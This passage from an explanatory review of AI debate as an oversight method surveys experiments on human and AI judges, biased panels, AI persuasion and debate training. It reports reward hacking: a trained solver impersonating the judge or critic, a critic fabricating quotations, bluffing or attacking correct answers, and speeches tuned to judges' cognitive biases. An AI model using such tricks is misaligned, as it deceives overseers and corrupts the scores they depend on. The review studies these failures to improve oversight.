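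It is unclear whether this would work for AI risk. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested similar methods on 3,957 items, including tests of whether a model was lying and whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. People and models made different mistakes, so always choosing whichever was right would have raised accuracy from 65.3% for the model alone to 78.0%. But even the best rules for choosing between them scored, on average, 0.3 points below whichever source was better.

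Shi and colleagues also showed people three possible answers in random order, with a short reason for each and no sign of which the model preferred. On questions that the model got wrong when it answered alone, groups of three people were right 20.6% of the time with this help and 36.7% without it. In the test about lying, when the model's preferred answer was wrong and another answer on the list was right, only 11% of those who picked from the list chose the right one. The comparison can't prove that the help caused the drop. It also wasn't a debate, since one model wrote all three reasons and nobody attacked any of them. But the results do suggest that listing alternatives isn't enough to make people weigh them.

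### Maps of an argument

A reader can also study a dispute without a live debate. Kialo, a website launched in 2017, arranges arguments as a tree. The main claim is at the top, with arguments for and against it in two columns below, and each argument can have its own pros and cons. Every entry must be shorter than 500 characters. The company counted over 720,000 claims in 18,000 public debates by July 2023. Someone who doubts one step can open that branch and skip the rest, much as a judge in Irving and colleagues' debate hears only one line of argument.

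But the tree can hide a rebuttal. Suppose somebody adds "The company tested its model for sabotage" as a point in favour of releasing it, and somebody else replies that the tests took an afternoon. The reply goes one level down, so a reader who looks only at the top level sees the claim without it. Users can also rate a point without opening the replies beneath it. Research on Kialo has found that a reader who starts with the most popular comments sees more of the winning arguments than one who starts with the oldest. That is little evidence of whether the reader ends up with a more accurate view. The site's founder has suggested comparing Kialo with long articles to see which changes more minds, but that wouldn't show whether the new views were more accurate either.

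Kialo depends on volunteers to enter the arguments. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) had AI models extract them from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many leading figures in AI. Episodes typically run two to three hours, so listening to all 493 would take roughly 1,000 to 1,500 hours. The models summarised what each guest said about AI risk and broke it into conclusions and the premises behind them, including premises the guest seemed to rely on without stating. They labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgement. Then they paired optimists with pessimists and looked for premises that couldn't both be true.

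Structured debate can reduce a disagreement to a few questions. One example pairs Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the dangers are overstated, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence can't be controlled. Their arguments contain 23 premises, but the models found only seven conflicts between them and three independent questions. The first question is whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. If the two men agreed on that, four of the conflicts would disappear. The other two are whether good AI systems could undo the damage done by rogue ones, and whether the history of people finding countermeasures to new technology applies to a disaster that allows no second chance. These three questions are a reasonable place for a busy reader to start.

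Koçak and colleagues compared 9,182 pairs across the whole argument about existential risk. About 40% of the independent conflicts were over causes and 26% over forecasts, compared with 19% over current facts and 11% over values. This suggests that a judge should spend little time checking each side's facts and more time examining how each side thinks one thing leads to another. However, the percentages describe one podcast's guests, and they measure how often conflicts occur, not how much each one matters, so one disputed fact may still decide a particular case.

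There is fairly good but limited evidence that the map is accurate. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. But they checked them against AI-written summaries of the interviews, so they wouldn't have noticed anything the summaries left out or distorted. The check also didn't test whether reading the map improves anyone's judgement. Koçak and colleagues don't assess whether any premise is true, and a clear map of two bad arguments could make a reader more confident than they should be.

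### What neither side brings up

A judge who reads only what two advocates have chosen will miss whatever neither wants to mention. Debaters defending opposite answers have a reason to raise facts that hurt the other side, but some facts matter to the decision without favouring either answer. If the debate is about whether a company's new model is safer than its last one, neither side gains by pointing out that both models are dangerous. Interests outside the debate can also lead both sides to leave something out. A critic who depends on the company for access to its models might not want to discuss how much that access restricts what critics can say, and the company won't raise it either.

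Shared assumptions are easier to miss because they can go unstated without anyone hiding them. Koçak and colleagues found that 76% of the conclusions in the podcasts they analysed rested on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Only about 9% of current facts went unstated, compared with about 40% of definitions and 43% of value judgements. Their method can recover some unstated premises by working out what an argument needs to make sense. It can't recover a fact that neither argument needs, and it doesn't show a shared assumption as a conflict. For example, LeCun and Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, so the list of their disagreements doesn't mention it. That omission is harmless, but the list would also omit a false assumption that both sides shared.

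A neutral search would be an easy way to partly make up for the awkward passages that advocates avoid, since in Perez and colleagues' experiment it found passages about as useful as those the advocates chose, on average. But it looks for sentences that resemble the question, so if the question was only which of two models is safer, it would probably miss evidence that both are dangerous.

Judges could instead keep some of their time for reading pages at random. An hour is enough for about 30 of the 186 pages. The judge then has a 16% chance of finding the neglected matter if it appears on only one page, and about an 84% chance if it appears on ten. Random reading won't help if the company left the matter out of the report. In that case, the judge has to be able to ask questions that neither debater raised, and know enough to think of them.

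## Whether debate corrects judges who start out wrong

In most experiments so far, the judges had no reason to prefer either answer before the debate began, but people who judge claims about AI risk usually do. A board member may already think that talk of catastrophe is overblown, or that AI companies can't be trusted, and will read both sides with that in mind. The experiments closest to this situation tested people with settled views on COVID-19 and people with mistaken beliefs about unfamiliar technologies.

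### Believers and sceptics on COVID-19

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) surveyed 650 people in the United States about the COVID-19 pandemic and picked 68 of them as judges. Half held mainstream views, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work.

Each judge read a claim, said whether it was true and how confident they were, then went through three rounds with either two AI debaters or a single AI adviser. The judge could ask questions in every round and judged the claim again at the end. GPT-4o played the debaters and the adviser. It could cite web pages, some accurate and some not, but the judge couldn't open them. The 121 claims came from a collection that earlier researchers had checked against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks are less effective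 than surgical ones, which someone who generally believes masks work could still get wrong.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Judges were right 10 percentage points more often after a debate than after a consultancy, in which they heard from a lone adviser. The advantage was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics, though the sceptics' figure is not statistically significant (p = 0.2). Both groups were about 7 points more accurate after debate than before it. The advantages differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics somewhat more accurate.

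The sceptics also started out almost as accurate as everyone else, so their general view of the pandemic was evidently a poor predictor of whether they would be right about a particular claim. The experiment is therefore a weaker test than it first appears of whether debate can correct people whose whole outlook is mistaken.

### Correcting errors and preventing them

Debate can leave judges more accurate than consultancy does by correcting more wrong answers or by overturning fewer right ones. The published figures allow a count of both. Among mainstream judges, debate corrected 36 of the 83 answers that began wrong, and consultancy corrected 35 of 83. But consultancy turned 52 of 144 right answers into wrong ones, compared with 20 of 149 for debate. So almost all of debate's 15-point advantage in accuracy came from judges who started out right and stayed right.

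When the lone adviser argued against what the judge believed, it persuaded 75% of the judges who were wrong and 51% of those who were right. Debate corrected only about 45% of wrong answers, so an honest adviser corrects more people than a debate does, but judges can't tell whether their adviser is honest. If judges always responded to advisers as they did here, an adviser who was right about 70% of the time would leave them as accurate as a debate did, and one who was right more often would leave them more accurate.

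Judges who started out wrong were harder to correct the more confident they were. Debate changed the minds of 62% of those whose initial confidence was below 40 out of 100, half of those between 40 and 70, and a third of those above 70. Consultancy changed the minds of slightly more of the most confident judges (42%), though the difference could easily be chance. People with firm views about AI risk probably resemble these most confident judges.

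The way Rahman and colleagues chose the judges is also a problem. All 68 did consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debates therefore had more careful and more practised judges, which could account for some of the advantage. It probably doesn't account for all of it, because these judges were only slightly more accurate before the debates than before the consultancies.

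Debate did improve calibration. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the *Brier score*, the average of

(*c* − *o*)²,

where *c* is the judge's confidence in an answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *o* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. Judges went from 0.272 to 0.231 after debates, and from 0.266 to 0.335 after consultancies. In other words, their confidence was slightly worse than useless at first, became slightly informative after a debate, and became badly misleading after hearing from one adviser. Even after debates, judges who were more than 80% sure were right less often than they thought.

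### Ten topics that few people know

In the study by Carro and colleagues, each person judged only one exchange, so nobody could improve with practice. The topics were ten scientific and technological developments, such as quantum computers, nuclear fusion and artificial "mirror" molecules. Two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the debates.

The researchers first asked people a general question, such as whether anyone has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They then asked them to choose between two more specific statements. One said that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so held back an existing market. The other said that the United States had funded exploratory research and lost interest when supersonic flight proved unviable. Someone who thinks these aircraft never existed will naturally choose the second statement, which is false.

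The 92 people in the debate group were right only 41.3% of the time at the start, when guessing would give 50%. This is partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to hold the false general belief. Those people chose the right specific statement only 20% of the time, compared with 62% for those who held the true general belief.

Bad luck probably contributed too. The average starting accuracy across all the experiments with people was 48.5%, and people with a false general belief started at 37.5% in the consultancy group, compared with 20% in the debate group. If some of the debate group were guessing, a second guess could have brought them closer to 50% with no help from the debate. The study didn't include a group that answered the question twice without a debate, which would have shown how large this effect was.

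After the debate, accuracy rose to 57.6%, with 53 of 92 people choosing the correct one of two statements. The increase is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the final accuracy is modest, since 92 people guessing at random would do at least that well about 9% of the time. People who began with the false general belief improved the most, from 20% to 44%, but most of them still chose the wrong statement.

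In the consultancy group, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves accuracy and consultancy doesn't, but they report no direct test of one against the other for human judges. A significant change in one group and none in the other doesn't establish that the groups differ. The final scores are 9 points apart, a gap that chance could easily produce with groups of 92 and 80 people. The changes differ by 19 points, but 10 of those points come from the debate group's lower start. A larger share of the consultancy group also held the true general belief (60%, compared with 51% of the debate group).

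The same count of corrected and lost answers is possible here, and it can be set beside the count for COVID-19.

| | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, debate | 45% (74 of 165) | 15% (43 of 283) |
| COVID-19, consultancy | 46% (79 of 173) | 31% (85 of 275) |
| Ten technical topics, debate | 35% (19 of 54) | 11% (4 of 38) |
| Ten technical topics, consultancy | 41% (16 of 39) | 44% (18 of 41) |

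In both studies, debate corrected no larger a share of wrong answers than a lone adviser who argued for the wrong side half the time, but it misled far fewer people who had been right. The second study is small, but the two studies show the same pattern despite using different topics, judges and AI models. For AI risk, this suggests that debate might do more to keep a regulator with a sound view from being misled by a bad report than to change the mind of a regulator who is already mistaken.

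### Confidence, and claims the debate didn't cover

Someone who collects many verdicts could improve accuracy by keeping only the confident ones. In Carro and colleagues' pooled results, 61.3% of verdicts from human judges who had read a debate were right. Among verdicts given with confidence of at least 75 out of 100, 74% were right. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75% and left only 28% of the verdicts.

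This is more useful to a developer training an AI model, who can discard most of the verdicts, than to a regulator with one decision to make. Its usefulness also depends on where the confidence came from. In consultancies, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 while accuracy fell slightly. In debates, confidence rose less, from 58 to 68, and accuracy also rose. A regulator who has heard only from the company and feels sure should probably not give that confidence much weight.

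Another group of 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. For example, someone who had read about American policy on supersonic flight might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. If the debate had corrected readers' general beliefs, they should have done better on the second question too. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question, before the debate, and 58.4% on the second, after it. The second figure is not significantly better than chance.

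Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, because people did about equally well on the debated question and on a related one. But the true difference could be 15 points in one direction or 13 in the other, so the evidence is compatible with both full transfer and none. Transfer matters for AI risk because a debate can cover only a few of the claims in a long report, and the organisers would hope that a judge who had changed their mind about one safety test would look differently at the next.

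### Several judges

In theory, a jury helps only if its members don't share the same mistakes. Carro and colleagues tested this by taking people who had read the same debate and answered separately, sorting them afterward into 72 groups of three, and counting each group's votes. Majority voting was right 43.1% of the time with the answers from before the debate and 62.5% with the answers from after it. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, and the latter was the highest accuracy that any method reached with human judges.

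Most of that improvement came from the debates rather than the voting. Individual accuracy rose 13 points, since 43 of the 216 people moved to the right answer and 15 moved away from it. Voting increased the gain to 19 points, but it also strengthened the effect of people's initial beliefs. After the debate, weighted voting gave the right answer 86% of the time in groups where most members started with the true general belief, and 44% of the time where most started with the false one. A panel on AI risk made up mainly of people with the same mistaken view would presumably do badly too, and nobody would know beforehand that the view was mistaken.

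Letting the judges talk to each other didn't make them more accurate. After reading a debate, people joined small chat groups for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator who encouraged everyone to contribute. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In a variant, each person discussed the question with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance, and confidence again rose by five points. On this evidence, panel organisers would do better to collect votes before any discussion.

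### AI models as biased judges

AI judges are cheaper than people, and researchers can give them any opinions. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o *personas*, which are instructions to answer as a particular kind of person. They copied each persona's age, background, politics and beliefs about COVID-19 from a real participant in their survey. After a debate, these judges were right 78.5% of the time if the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% if they didn't. GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8% of the time, and people were right 70.1% of the time.

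Rahman and colleagues see this as a sign that models with personas could help supervise advanced AI. But it is odd that a model became more accurate by imitating people less accurate than itself, and the imitation wasn't very good. In debates, the model with a persona gave the same verdict as the person it was imitating 66% of the time, while the model without one agreed with that person 68% of the time. Two judges as accurate as these whose mistakes were unrelated would agree about 61% of the time. So the high scores may be a useful fact about GPT-4o, but they are weak evidence of how people with those beliefs would respond to a debate.

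The same researchers compared debate with a single adviser on 184 claims about climate change, using only AI judges. The adviser helped the judges a lot when it argued for the right answer and misled them badly when it argued for the wrong one, while debate gave steadier results. About four fifths of the claims were true, so a judge could have scored well by calling every claim true.

Carro and colleagues got mixed results from AI judges. When the models had no instructions about what to believe, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%. It made no significant difference to GPT-4o or two Gemini models, and Claude Sonnet 4 may have got worse. Gemma-3-4B, a very small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Much of this drop depended on the order of the arguments. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the case for the true statement came first and 27.3% when it came second.

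Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold a false general belief. Debate moved some models towards the truth and others further from it. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%, while GPT-5.2 dropped from 16.7% to 5.6%. They told each model to answer from its assigned point of view but to revise that view if the debate gave strong enough reasons, and they acknowledge that the results may partly measure how each model reconciles these two demands. A person who doubts that quantum computers exist isn't following an instruction, so these results are poor evidence about people.

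They argue that people gained more because debate works best when it supplies facts the judge lacks. The models had probably been trained on most of the facts, while the people mostly hadn't seen them. This agrees with the experiments on hidden stories, where debate helped by bringing out evidence. It also suggests that debate will help less when a judge already knows the main facts about AI risk but has drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

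Panels of AI judges did worst when all the members were copies of one model. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority abandoned a right answer during discussion 16.5% of the time and corrected a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed several models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, and discussion raised overall accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped. Forcing three copies of one model to reach a consensus cut their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Panels of seven did no better than panels of three.

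### Judges who trust the source

A judge can also be biased by who is speaking. Someone who has found an AI model reliable for years may believe its claims about its own safety before hearing any argument. *Confirmation bias*, by Gabriel Recchia of Modulo Research and six colleagues, examines this kind of trust.

In the main experiment, 106 British freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. The questions were about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and translation into Lojban, an invented language. For each question, people first gave a probability for each of two answers. They then saw GPT-4's answer and its reasons, knowing that the model was usually but not always right. They spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI, and gave a final probability. Half of them also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up.

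GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. People were right on 74% without the suggestions and 73% with them. After weeks of work, they did no better than if they had accepted every answer the model gave. On average, their research also made them more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Many seem to have treated finding no contradiction as confirmation. One wrote that nothing they had read specifically disputed the model's answer, so they could only conclude that it was correct.

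Better suggestions might have worked. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. But this problem is realistic, because a model that hasn't detected its own mistake will struggle to direct people to it.

An earlier pilot with 192 people came closer to debate. Everyone could chat with an older model, GPT-3.5, and half also read its arguments for both answers. Those who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others and 75% for the model alone. The two-sided arguments may have helped people a little, but again people did no better than if they had deferred to the model.

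Recchia and colleagues also reexamined why people with an unreliable AI assistant did so well in the study by Bowman and colleagues. On the study's factual questions, people who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the assistant than those who answered incorrectly (an average of 4.5 versus 5.6), and people who sent no messages did best. Recchia's group suspects that people answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the assistant when they didn't. That strategy raises accuracy without anyone catching an error, and it gives no protection once the model outperforms the judge on every topic. The pattern doesn't prove this explanation, since people may simply talk longer about hard questions. It also didn't appear in the study's questions about long stories.

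The three studies disagree mainly about what debate should be compared with. Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues compare it with an adviser who is wrong half the time. Recchia and colleagues argue that the baseline should be open consultancy, and say they know of no published test with human judges and a leading model as the adviser in which an oversight method beat it. On the COVID-19 figures, an adviser would need to be right only about 70% of the time to match debate, and GPT-4 did better than that on law and surgery. However, Recchia and colleagues didn't test debates with several rounds, and they say little can be concluded from their results about stronger methods.

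Recchia's group was also the only one of the three that asked people to look things up. These freelancers became more attached to wrong answers, even with 20 minutes and an internet connection. Most of them apparently failed to find evidence against the model's answer, which an opponent who wants to win a debate would at least look for. No one has tested whether having such an opponent is enough to overcome trust in the model. A cautious organiser could ask judges for their opinion before they learn the company's conclusion, and show them the debate before the company's report.

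### When there is no answer key

In both debate experiments, the researchers knew the answers, so they could tell whether a judge's change of mind was a correction or a mistake. Carro and colleagues wrote their own true and false statements from reliable sources, but no expert in the subjects checked them, so their answers may contain errors.

They also explain that they avoided more divisive topics because where people hold the strongest beliefs, as in politics, there is often no objective answer to score them against. Researchers therefore usually have to choose between studying strong beliefs and having a reliable answer key. COVID-19 is a rare exception, because people felt strongly about it and scientists had settled many of the facts. A forecast that AI will cause a catastrophe also attracts strong beliefs, but nobody can look up whether it is right.

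If a debate moves someone's estimate of that risk from 30% to 10%, an observer can't tell whether the estimate is now closer to the truth or further from it. The same problem arises when people who disagree about AI risk talk for weeks instead of minutes. It is also hard to interpret a debate that changes nobody's mind. About three quarters of the verdicts in both experiments were the same after the debate as before it, and the researchers had an answer key that showed many of those judges had been right to hold firm. Without an answer key, they couldn't have told whether the debate had protected sound views or failed to shift mistaken ones.

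Organisers could instead hold debates on the smaller factual claims on which a forecast depends, such as whether a company's tests would have caught a model that was hiding its abilities. Experts can check the answers to some of these, at least eventually. But this would improve the forecast only if people who changed their minds about the smaller claim also adjusted the forecast by the right amount. The nearest evidence comes from the 89 people who answered a related question after their debate, and they did not do significantly better than chance.

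## Whether debaters who play to win defeat the judge

Most of the AI debaters in experiments so far were general-purpose models instructed to argue. A company that trained a model through debate would reward it thousands of times for winning, so the model would get better at whatever wins. Irving and colleagues expected this to make debaters more truthful, but it could also teach them to win by exploiting the judge's mistakes (judge hacking). Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, though those debaters couldn't pass off invented quotations as real.

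### Speeches that play on people's biases

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Gefei Liu and colleagues at Brown University asked 369 people to judge debates about detective puzzles. Each person read one debate, written by AI models, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The judges hadn't read the story and earned a small bonus for picking the culprit. About four fifths read a version in which the researchers had altered one side's speeches to play on a known bias, such as the tendency to favour longer answers.

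The alterations moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), enough to turn an even split into about 59 to 41. The researchers tried four biases, whose estimated effects ranged from 7 to 11 points. None of these effects was statistically significant on its own, since only about a fifth of the judges saw each bias.

The shift helped true and false accusations alike. This is less alarming than a trick that works only for liars, because the effects might cancel if both sides use it. A model that learns from its wins and losses would probably use such tricks on both sides, since they help whichever answer it is defending. Disputes between people are less even, because a company can hire professional writers to defend its risk report, while a scientist who criticises it may have neither the money nor the inclination to do the same.

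Tricks that help both sides also make the truth matter less. The judges were right 63% of the time on the two puzzles where the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% on the two where that debater spoke second. The average is about 52%, so being right put a debater roughly 2 points above an even split, while an altered speech added 8.6. A debater who cared only about winning these debates would have done better to work on style than to pick the right suspect. The 2-point figure is very rough, because it comes from only four puzzles, and Liu and colleagues had deliberately chosen the innocent suspect whom readers most often blamed. The speaking order also never changed within a puzzle, so the gap between 63% and 41%, which they attribute to that order, may exist just because two of the puzzles were easier.

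The 8.6 points may overstate what an ordinary attempt at manipulation would achieve, because the researchers first tried each altered debate on six AI models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the altered side and none moved away. But training would select for what works much more thoroughly than this filter did.

A bigger limitation is that the opponent's speeches stayed the same when the other side's changed, so the opponent never pointed out the trick, which a debate is supposed to make possible. Pointing it out might have helped. The 88 people who correctly identified the altered side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But they identified it after giving their verdict, and people who had already rejected a side may have been readier to call it biased.

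### People against AI persuaders

A human critic might also have to argue against an AI model, or against a company that uses one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with skilled human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or model trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again.

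The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time, and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's views 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject. The AI models moved people's views a further 4.6 points (3.1 to 6.1). Many of the debaters then spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place, and the models still beat them by 4.1 points. In a separate test with real money, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for a charity.

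The models' advantage seems to come mainly from how much they can write. Their replies averaged 294 words and began almost immediately, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

Nobody argued the other side in these conversations, and the policy questions had no answer key, so the results don't show that a model could beat an equally capable opponent who was right. But they do show that a company's model would have an unfair advantage over an unaided human critic in a debate without limits on length and time. Irving and colleagues' theory requires debaters of about equal strength, and the organisers could get closer to that by giving the critic a model too.

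### Training a model to win

Researchers first tried training debaters on questions about stories that the judge hadn't read, but early efforts did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. In 2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported the first success, using models that practised against copies of themselves. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this work, compared debate with a single adviser, and only debate made the judge significantly more accurate as the models grew stronger. The debaters could quote the story and defended assigned answers, so the work did not show whether training would still help when a judge had to follow reasoning instead of quotations, or whether it would improve the answers a model chooses for itself.

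A model in training attempts a task many times, and the training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. *Reward hacking* happens when the model learns to raise its score by exploiting mistakes in the scoring instead of doing the task better. Judge hacking is a form of reward hacking when a judge gives the score.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic could prevent this. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, means training on scores from an AI judge. The work comes from Google DeepMind, and its lead author also led the nine-task study described earlier.

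The researchers used mathematics problems similar to those in a difficult American school competition. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both Alice, who writes a solution, and Bob, who criticises it. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the rest. Alice and Bob learned from every round, while the judge stayed the same. The researchers knew the answers but used them only to measure progress. For comparison, they also trained Alice with the same judge and no Bob, which resembles open consultancy.

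They measured the judge by its *Matthews correlation coefficient*, or MCC:

MCC = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)(*d* + *b*)(*d* + *c*)),

where *a* is the number of right answers the judge accepts, *b* the wrong answers it accepts, *c* the right answers it rejects, and *d* the wrong answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alice gets 70 problems out of 100 right. Early in training the judge accepts 63 of her right answers and 6 of her wrong ones, for an MCC of 0.69. Later it accepts 68 of the right answers and 24 of the wrong ones, and its MCC is 0.29. Alice's reward has risen from 69% to 92%, though she solves no more problems than before.

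Something like this happened when there was no critic. The judge's MCC fell steadily, and Alice's accuracy peaked and then declined while her reward kept rising. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. The judge's written evaluations also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

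With Bob playing, the judge's MCC held steady for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. She still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but she didn't develop the impersonation trick.

| How Alice trained | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Her answers checked directly | 77.3% |

The last row shows roughly the best that this kind of training could achieve. Without a critic, Alice finished 4.7 points short of it, and the critic recovered 2.1 of those points, or

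(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%.

Kenton and colleagues report this gain of two points as "45% performance gap recovered", which sounds much bigger. The top figure comes from a single training run.

They rightly put more weight on the stability. Someone who trains a model on questions without known answers can't see when its accuracy peaks and so wouldn't know when to stop. But the table compares debate with the most accurate point in the training without a critic.

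Some of the stability may come from slower learning, though. To keep the two-player training under control, the researchers made each adjustment to the model about a quarter of the usual size and used only half of each batch of examples to teach Alice to solve problems. So at any given step, she had had much less practice at exploiting the judge. Slower learning probably isn't the whole explanation, because her accuracy stayed level after about 40% of the training. But a comparison with an Alice who learned equally slowly without a critic would have been more convincing.

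### What the critic learned

Bob had to keep his criticism short. In early experiments without a word limit, his criticisms grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues then tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, and deducted points when Bob exceeded them. All three limits kept the game balanced enough for Alice to keep learning. At 150 words, however, Bob became more aggressive, used bold text and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will probably hack the judge unless the rules restrict it.

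The 150-word limit may not leave enough room to explain a subtle error. In a dispute about whether a company's tests could have missed sabotage, a critic might need more than 150 words just to describe the tests.

Bob also became less honest as he trained. He had instructions to confirm correct solutions and criticise only errors that mattered. At first he often conceded, but late in training he rarely did, because he got no reward for agreeing with Alice. When she was right, he complained about skipped steps or quibbled over the wording of the problem, such as whether it meant real or complex numbers. He behaved in exactly the same way when his instructions were to make the strongest case against Alice.

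The pressure to win made Alice's answers more accurate, because she chose her own answer and the right one was usually easiest to defend. It also made Bob more willing to criticise a correct answer, because he could only win by attacking whatever she said. This supports Irving and colleagues' view that debaters should be free to choose their answers, and it is a reason to be wary of making someone a permanent critic.

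In another test, Kenton and colleagues instructed Alice to give wrong answers. She did so at first, but training taught her to ignore the instruction, and she reached about the same peak accuracy as usual. This suggests that, at least in mathematics, training a debater to win favors correct answers. But an instruction in a prompt is easy to unlearn, and Kenton and colleagues left testing a model that earlier training had taught to mislead to later work.

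They also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. Bob then easily swayed the judge by fabricating quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claiming that she had misread the question. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable again, and her accuracy nearly matched what she reached with the normal judge. A reply had made no difference with the normal judge. Earlier experiments also found little benefit from replies, but few of their debaters had trained to win, and replies may become useful once critics have learned to bluff.

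One result suggests a limit to how well this can work. The researchers trained Bob separately to tell right solutions from wrong ones, and he learned this reasonably well. But when they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the right verdict, he improved only slowly. He struggled to persuade the judge, perhaps because it was hard to sway or its verdicts were too erratic to learn from.

### Why a similar experiment found more judge hacking

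Kenton and colleagues compare their results with those of another team that trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics at about the same time. That team also found that the proposer became more accurate, but its judge became worse. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions because the critic had learned to condemn everything in harsh, emotional language. In longer debates, the critic sometimes first agreed that a solution looked correct, then called it wrong in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

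The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain this. The other team's model could already solve most of its problems, and Kenton and colleagues think this led the team to limit how long the model could think. They call this a key difference because their own model could still improve at both solving problems and criticising solutions. When most solutions are right, a critic rarely has a true objection to make, so it can usually earn rewards only by misleading the judge. The other team's critic could also write several hundred words. When Kenton and colleagues set no word limit, their own critic overwhelmed the judge too, so the two experiments' results are more alike than their conclusions.

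A proposer can improve even while its judge gets worse. Suppose the judge accepts only 10% of right solutions and 2% of wrong ones. It rejects nine out of ten right solutions, but a right solution is still five times as likely to earn a reward as a wrong one, so the proposer learns to produce right solutions. A regulator making a single decision doesn't get this benefit of averaging over thousands of verdicts.

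The research group Arcadia Alignment studied the same problem without training anything. Its researchers had a model write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 criticisms of each solution, then calculated what would happen if each player picked its best moves. If *J*(*s*, *c*) is the probability that the judge gives to solution *s* being right after reading criticism *c*, a proposer who faces the best possible critic should choose the solution that achieves

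max over *s* of [min over *c* of *J*(*s*, *c*)].

The proposer picks the solution that holds up best against the most damaging criticism. The researchers varied how hard each player tried to win by letting it choose from fewer or more options, up to 20 solutions at a time for the proposer.

One study used 28 problems in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. In programming, when there was no critic and the proposer picked whatever the judge liked best, the proposer won more often but was right less often. Adding a critic reversed this. Letting the proposer reply helped further in programming and puzzles but hurt in proofs. Making the critic try harder to win made no measurable difference to the proposer's accuracy. A model simply told to criticise did about as well as one that chose its most damaging attack.

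If that holds up, the adversarial contest in debate adds little beyond what an ordinary critic provides. Kenton and colleagues concluded the opposite from preliminary tests, in which a critic that didn't train alongside Alice gave no improvement over having no critic. The results may differ because of how strongly the proposer was optimized to win. Picking the best of 10 or 20 solutions can only find tricks the model would already use occasionally, and it treats each problem separately. Training can find a trick that works on every problem, such as impersonating the judge, and a fixed critic might not expose it. Arcadia Alignment's researchers also think a stronger critic may help once the proposer has learned to beat the simple one. They tested so few problems that they could also have missed a modest effect.

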